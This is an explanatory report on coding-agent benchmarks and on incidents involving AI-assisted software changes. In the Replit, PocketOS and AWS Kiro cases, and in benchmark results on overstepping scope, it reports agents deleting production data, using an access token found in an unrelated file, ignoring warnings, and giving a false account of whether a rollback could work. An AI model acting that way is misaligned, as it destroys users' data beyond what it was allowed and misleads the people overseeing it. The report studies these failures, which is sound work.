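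Foresight-SWE also provides little direct evidence about distributed systems, because each of its defects lies in a single project and a test on one machine can reproduce it. The pytest case rests on the false assumption that every virtual environment has the marker file, which an agent could have checked by reading about conda. But nobody could have learned from the code how much traffic Microsoft's mail gateway would take before it locked up. Agents that overlook a defect within one project seem unlikely to reliably foresee one that depends on other teams' services, but no benchmark of this kind has tested this.

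### Effects that build up over many changes

In Foresight-SWE, an agent makes a single change to code that people wrote. A company that uses agents every day will soon have them working on code written by other agents, where the next task can build on a small oversight from the last one.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 stretches of real project history. Each stretch leads from an old version of a Python project to a newer one, on average 233 days and 71 commits (saved changes) later. An architect agent examines which of the newer version's tests still fail and writes up to five requirements, which a programmer agent then implements. The cycle repeats up to 20 times.

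Their measure, EvoScore, rewards progress that lasts. If the old version passes 100 of the tests and the newer one passes 150, code that passes 120 has closed (120 − 100)/(150 − 100) = 0.4 of the gap. Code that passes only 90 gets (90 − 100)/100 = −0.1. With *aᵢ* as the result after round *i*, the score is

EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

A γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight, so an agent loses points if quick early gains make later work harder. As γ rose, GPT and DeepSeek models fell in the ranking and Kimi and Qwen models rose. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company.

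Most of the 20 models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. Even a low error rate per round can produce such figures, because the chance of causing at least one regression grows over as many as 20 rounds.

The setup makes these numbers worse than they would be in practice. The programmer agent could not run tests, which a coding agent would normally do after every edit. A regression also counts even if a later round repairs it. And since no human team worked under the same rules, the figures can't be used to compare agents with people.

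*SWE-CI* also does not show why later rounds go badly. The agent may be struggling with its own earlier code, or the remaining work may be harder. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in October with the SWE-Maintain benchmark, in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* It has 100 sequences of three tasks, from 50 Python projects. Agents did the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from their own. Five coding systems with two models each produced 1,996 comparisons.

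Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of these later tasks when they built on their own work than when they built on the developers' code. The gap was 4.0 points for the second task and 7.2 for the third. For the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the later gap. When the code also had to pass all tests from earlier tasks, the gap was 14.0 points, with success rates of 33.6% on the developers' code and 19.6% on the agents' own.

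Most of this loss came from failures that agents carried forward. In 68% of the comparisons, the agent's own starting code already failed tests from an earlier task, and only 1.9% of those runs ended with every test passing. In one project, an agent had to write a function that reads a set of code changes from text. The function lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, so it failed its tests. In the next task, the agent found its own faulty method in the code and copied it.

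In the other 32% of comparisons, the agent's code passed all earlier tests, and the disadvantage disappeared. Pan and colleagues excluded a few tasks that the earlier changes had already solved or that they couldn't evaluate. On the rest, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). They conclude that teams should keep all old tests and run them after every change.

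That advice is sound, but the experiment may overstate how many failures a team would inherit. The agents never saw the hidden tests, so they could not know what they had left broken. They had solved only 14–53% of the first tasks on their own track, depending on the system and model, so many of the inherited failures come from tasks that an agent never completed. A team that rejects unfinished work would start later tasks from better code.

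Code can also pass every earlier test and still cause failures later. In the project parse_crontab, which interprets schedules such as "every Monday at 9", an agent had to make the code work with Python 3, which no longer has a function called `xrange`. The human developer made the old name refer to the replacement function throughout the file. The agent corrected only the places that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next one. Later code in the project used the old name again, and when the agent had to add an unrelated feature for weekdays, 8 of 10 tests failed because `xrange` was undefined.

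Pan and colleagues describe the agent's change as fixing only the symptoms. It may be fairer to say that the change was incompatible with later code, which the agent could not see. That code came from the project's real history, in which the old name still worked. People working on the agent's version would probably have noticed the missing name the first time they ran their code.

### Does agent code make later work harder if it passes the tests?

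An earlier study, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, June 2026), conflicts with the reassuring part of these results. Shaswat Patel, who also led the work on Foresight-SWE, ran it with a different group. They took real programming tasks, emptied the functions that each task concerned and had an agent rewrite them from a description. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the tests for the old behaviour. The same agent then did the original task twice, once on the human code and once on its own version.

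Agents solved fewer tasks on agent code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, even though that code should have been as good a starting point as the code that passed all earlier tests in SWE-Maintain. The largest drop was 13.1 points. Agents solved more tasks in three combinations, one of which had only 16 tasks, and the same number in the last. The average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

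Standard measures of complexity did not explain the difference. Differences in how the two versions handled invalid input and errors were a better predictor. For example, the human code might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's code silently continues with an empty one. Among tasks that an agent solved on only one of the two versions, the odds that the human version was the one that worked were 1.83 times as high when the versions differed in this way. But when a language model examined 262 cases in which only the human version had worked, it traced the failing test to such a difference in only 20.6% of them, and the causes of most of the others remain unknown.

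Several things could explain why the studies conflict. Patel and colleagues used older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and ran each task once without measuring how much results vary by chance. Half of the human changes in SWE-Maintain were 17 lines or shorter, so it may have had too few large tasks to reveal the problem. The developers' tests may also favour the developers' own choices, as many did in WideSWE. That would make the comparison less fair to agents, but by Hyrum's law, departing from those choices would matter in a real system too.

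Tidier code may not solve the problem either. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), agents did 33 tasks on clean and messy versions of otherwise matching code. They were no more likely to complete the tasks on the clean version, although they reopened files they had already edited about a third less often. A team that wants to protect later work would probably gain more from writing a test for what happens when a value is missing than from tidying the code, especially if other services rely on the resulting error.

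## Do coding agents notice a gap in their instructions, and does asking help?

An agent that is unsure what should happen when a value is missing can guess, inspect the system for evidence, ask somebody, or stop without acting. It has the same options whenever an instruction is underspecified, which means the instruction does not make clear which operation, object or scope the user intends. For example, "Delete the old test orders" is underspecified if two tables in the web shop's database fit that description.

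### When a question is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a guess is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong guess, and *c* the cost of a question, including the delay. Asking pays when

p × L > c

Suppose the agent is 90% sure which table the user means, and a question costs 10 euros of somebody's time. If the agent only moves the table to an archive, reversing a mistake costs about 20 euros. The expected loss from guessing is 0.1 × 20 = 2 euros, so the agent should guess. If it permanently deletes a table that has no backup, a mistake might cost 50,000 euros. The expected loss is then 5,000 euros, and the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.98% sure.

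The same rule applies to inspection if *c* is replaced with the effort of looking. An agent can check the order dates in both tables within seconds, so it should usually do that first.

The rule fails if the agent misjudges *p*. An agent that puts the chance of a mistake at 0.01% when it is really 10% expects to lose 5 euros and goes ahead with the deletion. Such misjudgements are likely, since agents tend to overrate their own work. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents ask for clarification, says that current benchmarks unintentionally encourage guessing. On a benchmark with hidden tests, an agent that stops to ask scores zero, the same as one that guesses wrong, so guessing can only help its score.

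### Operations instructions with something missing

Guessing is riskier when the agent works on running systems. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on routine operations work, such as deleting old branches, undoing releases and silencing alerts. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 tasks, each modelled on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. Each task has one complete instruction and 31 variants derived from it, which makes 2,208 instructions in total. They differ in how clearly they state the operation (four levels), how precisely they identify the object (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared or production system (two levels). The system and the correct action stay the same within each task, so any difference in behaviour comes from the wording.

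The agents ran without needing to ask for permission. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had overstepped, either by acting on the wrong object or by doing more than necessary.

| Agent program and model | Acted correctly | Overstepped | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
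| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

In most of the remaining runs, the agent only analysed the problem or proposed a plan. The paper's abstract gives a higher rate of overstepping, 55.8–67.8%, but only among runs in which the agent acted.

Naming the object made the largest difference. Agents' actions were correct 67.9% of the time when the instruction identified the object exactly, compared with 8.6% when it used a phrase like "the old one". Vagueness about the operation did less harm, lowering the share of correct actions from 50.9% to 29.4%. Users can prevent many mistakes by naming the exact branch or database, although agents still overstepped in about a third of actions when the object was clear.

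The agents asked more often when it was less clear which object the instruction meant, but how far a mistake would spread made almost no difference. They acted in 65.5% of runs where the damage would stay contained and in 64.0% where it would spread. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear object gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of three branches to delete, while a dangerous setting doesn't point to any particular missing fact.

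This matters for distributed systems because agents did worst where many services share the same controls. They went beyond the necessary scope in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control, and in 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring. The rate for every other kind of task was 37.6% or lower. The infrastructure figure is rough because it comes from only a few tasks. An agent that changes a shared traffic rule to help one service may redirect requests for every service that uses the rule.

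Ji and colleagues recommend agent programs with a built-in way to ask the user, noting that Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex program as in OpenCode. But it overstepped equally often in both. The extra questions mostly replaced correct actions and harmless dry runs rather than mistakes. The two programs also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it gives no reason to think that more questions alone make an agent safer.

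They also advise keeping a human in the loop for shared infrastructure. That may protect less than it seems to, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests are surely fine, but people who approve nearly all of them may stop reading them. The models in this study are small or fairly old, and stronger ones may overstep less.

### Two deleted databases

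In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, whose service lets people build software by describing it, deleted data from the live database of the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. His instructions covered the main point. In his account on SaaStr, Lemkin recalls giving eleven warnings in capital letters, which the agent ignored as it kept changing code. The agent could delete the data because it had permission to write directly to live business data. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin had also assumed that preview, testing and production used separate databases, when Replit used one for all three.

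The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data (Fortune, 2025). So the agent may also be wrong about whether an action is reversible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had no access to the proper internal documentation, according to TechTarget. The company responded by separating development databases from production ones and building a mode in which the agent can only plan.

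The second case, in April 2026, began with a routine job at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the system (the staging environment). It found that some login details didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. The volume held the production database. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and also appeared to remove the backups. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of speaking to the founder, Jeremy Crane, but by his account the episode lasted 30 hours.

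The permission came from an access token, a stored key that the agent found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF, wrote that nobody at PocketOS knew the token could also delete volumes. It gave access to the whole account, as Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The missing fact was that the deletion would reach beyond staging. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked.

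The agent acted on that guess through Railway's older API, which deleted the volume immediately. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, and Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

Asking a question might not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. If the agent had asked, "May I delete the staging volume to fix the login problem?", a person who also mistakenly believed that only staging used the volume could easily have agreed. "Which environments use this volume?" would have been a better question, because somebody would have had to look up the answer.

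### When the workspace changes during the task

An instruction can also be complete when the agent receives it but become outdated later. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which something changes while the agent is working. It has ten scenarios for each of twelve kinds of change.

| Kind of change | What happens while the agent works |
|---|---|
| User's code | A user adds valid code in the part the agent is editing |
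| User's contract | A public interface or data format changes |
| Direct collaborator | A colleague changes the target code or something it uses directly |
| Indirect collaborator | Something further along the chain of dependencies changes |
| Runtime and resources | A process, network port, lock or cache changes |
| Tools and sessions | A login, permission or protocol changes, so earlier calls stop working |
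| External effects | The real outcome of an operation differs from what its response suggests |
| Disclosure | A hidden constraint on the same goal becomes visible |
| Corrective feedback | New evidence corrects an earlier belief |
| Revised goal | Someone with authority changes the goal |
| Stale evidence | A result describes an earlier state of the system |
| Misbound evidence | A result belongs to another request, branch or session |

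For each scenario, the researchers let the agent start, saved its state and ran it twice from there, once without the change and once with it. They repeated this at nine points in the work. To succeed after a change, the agent had to finish the task under the new conditions, preserve other people's valid work and recheck any facts that might be out of date.

All 17 systems did worse when something changed. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 67.35% to 24.79%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 62.01% to 18.33%. In one example, a colleague added a function to the web framework Django. GPT-5.6 Sol used the function at first, then deleted it while fixing the original problem. All 39 original tests passed because none covered the colleague's function.

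Agents coped best with changes they could see in the code. Kimi K3 succeeded in 63.5% of cases where a user had added code. That percentage covers only cases where it also succeeded without the change or had finished before the change arrived. 13 of the 17 systems never succeeded with external effects, a category that would include a lost payment confirmation. No system succeeded with changed tools and sessions or with stale evidence.

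Those zeros are less bad than they look, because the tasks were hard and the scoring is strict. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the four published examples of these two kinds even without the change. An agent can also repair the code correctly and still fail because it didn't check the current state at the required moment.

Telling agents that something had changed was not enough. In five of the systems, the researchers added a notice of the change, then a fresh view of the system, and finally removed the earlier conversation. Together, these steps raised success by 6 to 9 percentage points, but no system exceeded 17.54%. Removing the earlier conversation helped most in four of the five, which suggests that agents keep relying on what they read before the change.

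### Asking someone who knows

Two benchmarks from October 2026 let agents ask a simulated user questions. In Li, Wang and colleagues' *SWE-Clar* (2026), the user knows all the requirements, but the agent gets an incomplete request. The agent can ask any number of questions before it has to build the software without further help. The 100 tasks come from software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000.

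Asking made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking, 49% after asking, and 75% when it received the complete requirements at the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. Part of the gain probably comes from technical details that the tests depend on and an agent could not guess, such as the format of the results. The agents were also explicitly told to clarify such details, so the experiment does not show that agents ask questions unprompted.

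Agents can also make mistakes after getting answers. They later misdescribed 2.8–6.4% of the requirements that the simulated client had fully explained. Even GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models in the main comparison, failed a third of the tasks after asking its questions.

### Asking someone who doesn't

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who doesn't know some of the requirements and may be wrong about others. In one example, which is nearly the same as the web shop's request, checkout keeps timing out, so the user asks for a module that retries the payment. An agent that asks this user what a timeout means will get a wrong answer, but one that reads the logs can find out that the provider has usually charged the card already.

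The benchmark TiGanEval has 64 tasks with five requirements each. The first instruction covers at most two of them, but an agent can discover the rest from the code, the records or an experiment. The eight strongest models solved 61–83% of the tasks with complete instructions, but 3–28% at the first attempt with partial ones, even though they could ask questions. After each of up to three failed deliveries, the user described a visible consequence, such as a customer whose card was charged twice. This feedback raised the best result to 62.5%, but in the shop's case the agent would get it only after a customer had been harmed.

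Many agents had the evidence but didn't use it. In 21 of the 100 failures the researchers examined, the agent ran a check that showed the violation but never properly followed it up. In another 25 it replaced a documented rule with one of its own, and in 10 it followed the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it. Telling agents to treat the instruction as evidence, rather than as the complete specification, raised the share of requirements the eight models met on the first attempt by 16 to 34 percentage points. Making them write a plan first did not raise the number of tasks they solved.

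Liu and colleagues also studied 100 recorded sessions between real users and agents. In 56 of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Reviewers judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements by inspecting the project or the session so far. The agent would have needed a person for most of the rest.

### Questions that nobody can answer yet

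So the rule for asking needs another term. If *q* is the chance that a question brings out the right fact, asking pays when

p × q × L > c

If nobody has foreseen an effect, nobody can describe it when the agent asks, so *q* seems to be zero however much is at stake. Worse, a confident "yes, go ahead" may lead the agent to stop looking for such effects.

But a question can also prompt people to investigate. Then *q* includes the chance that they find the answer, and *c* includes the cost of investigating. With a 10% chance of a 50,000-euro mistake, a day of checking that costs 800 euros is worthwhile if it has a 50% chance of revealing the problem if there is one, because it saves 2,500 euros on average (0.1 × 0.5 × 50,000). If the chance of revealing it is 5%, the check saves 250 euros on average, and the team should skip it.

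Neither benchmark tests this possibility. The client in SWE-Clar already knows everything, while the user in TiGanEval answers from existing beliefs and learns only from finished work. Precise questions would probably help more than vague ones. Someone asked "Does the provider charge again if we repeat a call whose reply was lost?" knows exactly what to look up, which they wouldn't if asked "Could this have side effects?" But the agent must already suspect a problem to ask such a precise question. The prompt to look for unmentioned cases, which improved stronger models' foresight, might help it notice one.

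An unforeseen effect may also follow from facts that different people already know. Before the Microsoft 365 outage, an agent reading the July update might have noticed that many requests would wait for one lock. Other engineers knew which machines they used for load tests. Asking whether those machines had as many processor cores as the ones in production would have connected these facts, though that question is much easier to think of now. Asking probably wouldn't have helped before the failure at Twitter, because nobody knew how much load the service could take.

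## Have AI-assisted changes made production systems less reliable?

An overload at Twitter, a locked-up mail gateway and two deleted databases can't show whether software in general has become less reliable since companies began to use coding agents. That depends on how many changes companies make and what share of them fail. News reports complicate matters, because "AI caused the outage" can mean four different things:

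- AI wrote the faulty code.
- AI gave bad advice, and a person acted on it.
- An AI agent acted with more access than it should have had.
- AI increased the number of changes, and with it the number that went wrong.

A better model may write code with fewer faults, but stopping an agent from deleting a server requires tighter permissions, and neither helps engineers who suddenly have eight times as many updates to install. So far, there is only weak public evidence that AI-written code fails more often in production, but much stronger evidence that AI has increased the number of changes.

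### Two disputes at Amazon

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding tool Kiro change a running system. Four people told the Financial Times that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour outage. Amazon called this "user error, not AI error", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

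Amazon also said that the interruption in one of 39 regions affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. It said no customer had asked about the interruption. Employees had told the Financial Times of at least one other recent disruption involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false".

The two accounts of the December event are fairly consistent. The permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent, if the newspaper's sources are right, chose to delete. Amazon argues that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The permissions would have allowed that, but an engineer who wanted a small change might not have rebuilt the whole environment to make it. The case provides little evidence about large outages. Two months earlier, a 15-hour AWS outage had disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, which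 Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software.

The second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping website, which had four severe incidents within a week in March 2026. One left customers unable to check out or see prices or their account details for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts what the Financial Times and CNBC learned from internal documents. A note for a meeting about the outages originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting, and the Financial Times saw both versions. In documents obtained by CNBC, senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

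Amazon replied that only one incident had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also described the meeting as routine and denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI. In a further statement, Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user error do more damage than they should have (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*).

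The disagreement is partly about wording, since "GenAI-assisted changes" could include a change that an engineer made by hand on an agent's advice. The main disagreement is over how many incidents involved AI. The note described a pattern over several months, and Amazon's reply may cover only the incidents in March. The deletion may have hidden an embarrassing finding or removed a premature one. Amazon has the incident records but also sells Kiro. The journalists saw documents about the incidents, not the changes themselves.

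If Amazon's account of the wiki is right, "unrelated to AI" is an overstatement, because the engineer acted on the agent's answer. The outdated page contained a false domain assumption that could also have misled someone reading it directly. But a wiki page usually shows when it was last edited, and an agent's answer may omit that date.

### The patches of November 2026

The Microsoft 365 outage was the first in a week of failures in the United States. On 17 November the National Security Agency (NSA) lost its internal network for classified information, and the same week JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had outages. Officials ruled out cyberattacks. A theory soon spread that AI models were finding security flaws so quickly that organisations were rushing to install patches (updates that repair such flaws), and that some patches had broken the systems they were meant to protect.

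Most of the evidence that AI-assisted changes have made production systems less reliable is second-hand. The main accounts are *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), and *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026).

| What they said | Who said it | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Rushed fixes for AI-found flaws caused the outages | Bank executives and the NSA, privately to members of Congress | Three unnamed people told the Washington Sun (Stanciuc) |
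| Botched patches had a link to the NSA and bank outages | A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner | Statement to Fortune (Forlini) |
| Companies are patching "on much larger scale" than before | Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence | Interview (Deutscher) |
| Some outages followed "a deluge of patches" | Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks | Post on X (Forlini) |

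Warner's spokesperson, Clayton and Arora spoke on the record, but none of them identified a particular patch or explained how it failed. The banks and the NSA would know, but their account reached the public only through unnamed sources. The explanation is plausible for the banks and the NSA, but it doesn't fit every outage that week. Microsoft traced its outage to a July update. The Federal Aviation Administration had a problem with a router in Arkansas, and airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights.

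Even if the reports are correct, they describe AI finding flaws, and none states that AI wrote the patches. AI changed the number of repairs and the time available to test them. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

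Forlini also found disagreement about who is to blame. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, called the outages a failure of implementation, because the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it will affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared the patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying flaws. Nobody has published the figures needed to settle this. They would have to include the attacks that the patches prevented, which, unlike outages, leave no record.

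### More changes, more incidents

The number of incidents that changes cause is the number of changes multiplied by the share that cause an incident. If a company makes 1,000 changes a month and 2% of them cause an incident, it has 20 such incidents a month. If AI then triples the number of changes and the share stays at 2%, it has 60.

| | Changes a month | Failure rate | Incidents a month |
|---|---|---|---|
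| Before AI | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Same failure rate | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |
| Half the failure rate | 3,000 | 1% | 30 |
| A third of the failure rate | 3,000 | 0.67% | 20 |

If the number of changes triples and the failure rate per change halves, incidents still rise by half, so customers see the service break more often even though each change is safer. To keep incidents constant, the failure rate has to fall by the same factor as the number of changes grows. With eight times as many security fixes, as at Microsoft, each fix would have to be one eighth as likely to break something.

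Faster repair can make up for some of this. If a system goes from 20 one-hour incidents a month to 30 incidents of 40 minutes each, customers still lose 1,200 minutes a month.

The multiplication also leaves out failures caused by conflicts between changes. Twenty changes in a week form 190 pairs, while 60 form 1,770, more than nine times as many. The changes in most pairs are unrelated, but conflicts can still grow faster than the number of changes. When something breaks, engineers also have three times as many recent changes to check for the cause.

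A tripling in the number of pull requests is realistic. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, they were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

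AI probably caused only part of this growth. When He and colleagues compared developers who had adopted AI with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate was that AI had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

The share of pull requests that engineers later reverted (undid) stayed flat, as did the share that needed fixes after merging. This is reassuring, especially since the share reviewed by a human had dropped from 89% to 68%. But pull request volume was 3.1 times as high, so there were also about 3.1 times as many reverts. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while new features grew 2.1 times. The researchers could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old defects or new ones, though developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written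 pull request with a fix than with a feature. The study did not count outages.

Spotify has seen similar growth in monthly code changes. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), the company responded by changing its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollbacks. It is unclear whether such measures can keep pace with the volume of changes.

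### Does an AI-written change fail more often?

The largest study of this, Google's own *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), tracked 3.52 million changes from April 2025 to April 2026. Google's tools record who or what produced each piece of code as it is written, so the researchers didn't have to guess afterwards. AI's share of new code in the major languages rose from 29% to 69% during the year.

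AI-written C++ changes failed to build into a runnable program about 1.3 times as often as human ones. They also drew nearly twice as many reviewer comments that had to be resolved before merging. After the changes were merged, engineers reverted the AI-written ones about 0.9 times as often as the human ones. Google's checks seem to have caught the additional faults before release, though this meant more work for reviewers. By the arithmetic above, even with a 10% lower failure rate, incidents would rise if the number of changes grew by more than about 11%.

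Such comparisons suffer from confounding: something other than who wrote the change explains the difference. Suppose easy changes fail 1% of the time and hard ones 5%, whoever writes them. If 80% of AI's changes are easy, its failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%. If only 40% of people's changes are easy, theirs is 3.4%. AI then looks almost twice as safe, although the two fail equally often on changes of the same difficulty.

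Tran and colleagues warn that AI use may be correlated with task difficulty or the author's experience. The AI-assisted changes were larger (a median of 89 changed lines, compared with 33), and larger changes are normally riskier, so size doesn't explain their lower revert rate. But they also contained a higher proportion of new code, which usually has few other programs depending on it yet.

To cope with the growth in AI-written code, Meta built a system called RADAR that approves some changes without a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that engineers reverted these changes a third as often as others, and that the changes caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. RADAR had chosen them because they looked safe, so the result shows that it can identify low-risk changes, but not that removing the reviewer makes changes safer.

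Results also differ between agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that, in public code, people reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits, but reverted commits by OpenHands, another coding agent, 34% more often. When a person fixed a bug in a file, an agent had made the previous change to that file less often than its share of the project's commits would predict. For Claude Code, it was a third as often as predicted. This comparison excludes bugs that the agents fixed themselves, and agents may work more on files that rarely have bugs.

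Evidence about code quality is mixed too. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) cites a study of 302,600 AI-attributed commits in which quality problems persisted and accumulated. It also cites an experiment with 151 professional developers that found no significant difference between code written with AI and code written without it in how easily others could later extend it. Neither result measures production failures.

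Revert counts also miss some problems, because they mainly cover faults that people notice soon and can undo. Microsoft's July update, for example, would have counted as a success. Tran and colleagues found a slower effect at Google that would not show up in reverts either. Over the year, processor use grew about 5% more in functions written largely by AI than in mostly human-written ones, and memory use grew about 8% more. No single change would look faulty, but the system would have less spare capacity when traffic rises.

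### What the surveys and vendors measured

The best-known survey comes from DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery. Its *2025 state of ai assisted software development* (2025) links greater AI use to higher throughput (teams deliver changes faster) and higher instability (more releases go wrong or need unplanned repairs). The previous year's survey linked a 25% increase in AI adoption to 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% more instability. So throughput appears to have improved as people learned to use the tools, but stability has not.

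Google Cloud (2025) attributes this to volume: more changes lead to instability unless a team has strong automated tests, good version control and fast feedback. That is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it because it compares people at one point in time. Teams under pressure to ship quickly may both use more AI and break more things.

The measurements are also rough. DORA scored AI adoption by how much people relied on AI, trusted its output and turned to it when they had a problem, not by whether AI wrote the change that failed. Respondents estimated what percentage of their changes had degraded the service by picking a range. One range runs from 8% to 16%, so a team's failure rate could nearly double without changing its answer. People can also badly misjudge AI's effects. In an experiment by METR that Google cites, developers believed AI had made them 20% more efficient when it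 had slowed them down by 19%. Also, 61% of DORA's respondents had never used AI in agent mode, so the survey provides little evidence about coding agents.

DORA published a report on the return on investment in AI in May 2026. Darin Pope, the host of the podcast DevOps Paradox, summed it up in the episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) by saying that AI without good engineering "just scales your problems". In the report's financial model, the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6%, according to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). At those rates, a company that also doubled its changes from 1,000 to 2,000 would go from 50 failures to 120. The 6% comes from the model, not from a count of real incidents.

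Companies that sell tools for the problem report much larger effects. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, has data on 22,000 developers. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* says incidents per pull request have risen by 242.7%, to about 3.4 times the earlier level. Pull requests also grew in size by 51.3%, so incidents for the same amount of code would be closer to 2.3 times the earlier level.

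*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* presents a nearly identical 242% as a DORA finding, so neither number can be taken as confirmation of the other. The post adds that monthly incidents rose by almost 60%. If both figures were totals for the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half (1.6 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 0.47), but Faros AI says that output is up. Averaging over teams of very different sizes could produce this mismatch. Without the underlying counts, outsiders cannot tell how many more incidents there were.

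In a study of 470 open-source pull requests, CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, found an average of 10.83 issues in those written by AI and 6.45 in those written by people (reported in Woodruff, 2026, *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*). Most of these issues may never have caused an outage. The averages also don't account for the size of the pull requests. If the AI-written ones were larger than the human-written ones by the same ratio as at Google, they would contain fewer issues per line.

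Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 engineering leaders at large US and British companies in July and August 2026, and 81% reported a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*). The survey has no baseline, and it could easily have got a similar result even if AI had no effect on reliability. Suppose AI writes 70% of a company's changes and they are as risky as human ones. If changes cause two incidents in six months, the chance that at least one involves an AI-written change is 1 − 0.3² = 91%.

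Some vendor data point the other way. CircleCI, whose service runs automated tests, analysed more than 22 million test runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), reports that the success rate on teams' main codebases has recovered from a five-year low and that developers repair failures there sooner. Teams also run more checks per change than before. This suggests that teams are adapting, at least before release, since the data cover tests and not production.

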